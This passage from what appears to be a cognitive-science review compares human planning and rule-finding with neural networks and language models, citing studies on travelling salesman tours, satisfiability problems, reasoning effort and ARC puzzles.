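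Other work suggests that people, within their limits, search deeply only when it is useful. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), people facing an unfamiliar game imagine play quickly and shallowly, unlike practised four-in-a-row players. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found that chess players think longer in positions where more thinking is more useful, and that stronger players do this more. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid on their phones to collect "gems" without crossing their own track. Some grids could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead, and people adjusted how far they planned to suit the grid.

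### Whether a network would behave the same way

If only symbolic search produced these patterns, they would be evidence that people use it. But neural networks produce several of them too.

Yan and colleagues trained networks to draw tours by choosing one city after another. Among the networks that had never seen a human tour, the one that best matched people was trained first on the shortest tours and then with rewards for short ones. When it drew 100 tours per problem and kept the shortest, it scored 0.600 on a scale of similarity to human tours from 0 to 1, and it did as well as a network trained on human tours. It scored 0.565 when it drew only one tour per problem, and three classic heuristics scored about 0.45.

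These differences are less informative than they look. The shortest tour scored 0.592, so most of the similarity may come from human tours being good. One of the classic heuristics shared 57% of its links with human tours, about the same as the network, and scored lower mainly because it visited the cities in a different order. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) replaces explicit search with a network that learns to construct good tours directly.

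Networks have trouble with the same kinds of problems as people. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), most of the language models did well on satisfiability problems with few or many conditions per variable, but only about 10% of their answers were right in the hard middle region. R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, did better in that region than the others did on easy problems. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the dip in the middle resembles the one in people's performance.

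Networks also take longer on the problems that take people longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* compared models with people in four areas of reasoning and found that the length of a model's written reasoning predicted people's response times, both for individual problems and for types of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, according to MIT News in November 2025. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, note a dispute over whether this match reflects similar computation or only the models' wordiness. They tested two versions of GPT-OSS on six tasks and found that telling a model to put in more effort didn't change how well it matched people.

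A learner with distributed features can therefore show the human pattern of difficulty, at least roughly. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, and it means we can't tell from people's errors and delays which format they think in. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* makes good use of this by training networks on people's moves in four-in-a-row to estimate how predictable those moves are, then using the results to improve the search model.

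### Finding a rule

The experiments closest to the argument's subject are those in which people have to find a rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people worked on 75 ARC puzzles. The harder a puzzle turned out to be, the longer they tended to study the examples before starting it (a correlation of 0.69). Their approaches also differed more from one another on the harder puzzles, as one might expect if they were searching in different places.

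Even here, the experimenter has already divided the world into squares and colours, and there is a short rule to find. People spend longer looking at the examples on harder grids, which is consistent with a deliberate search for symbolic models. But they could also take longer because it is harder to see what is in the examples, or because they are slow to recognise a familiar pattern.

Laboratory puzzles may also make people look worse at planning than they are. Kryven and colleagues point out that most laboratory tasks lack the regularities of streets, buildings and landscapes, and that researchers often remove them on purpose. People can reuse their plans in ordinary surroundings, as they did in the structured mazes, so they may need far less search there than for a knapsack problem or a field of random dots.
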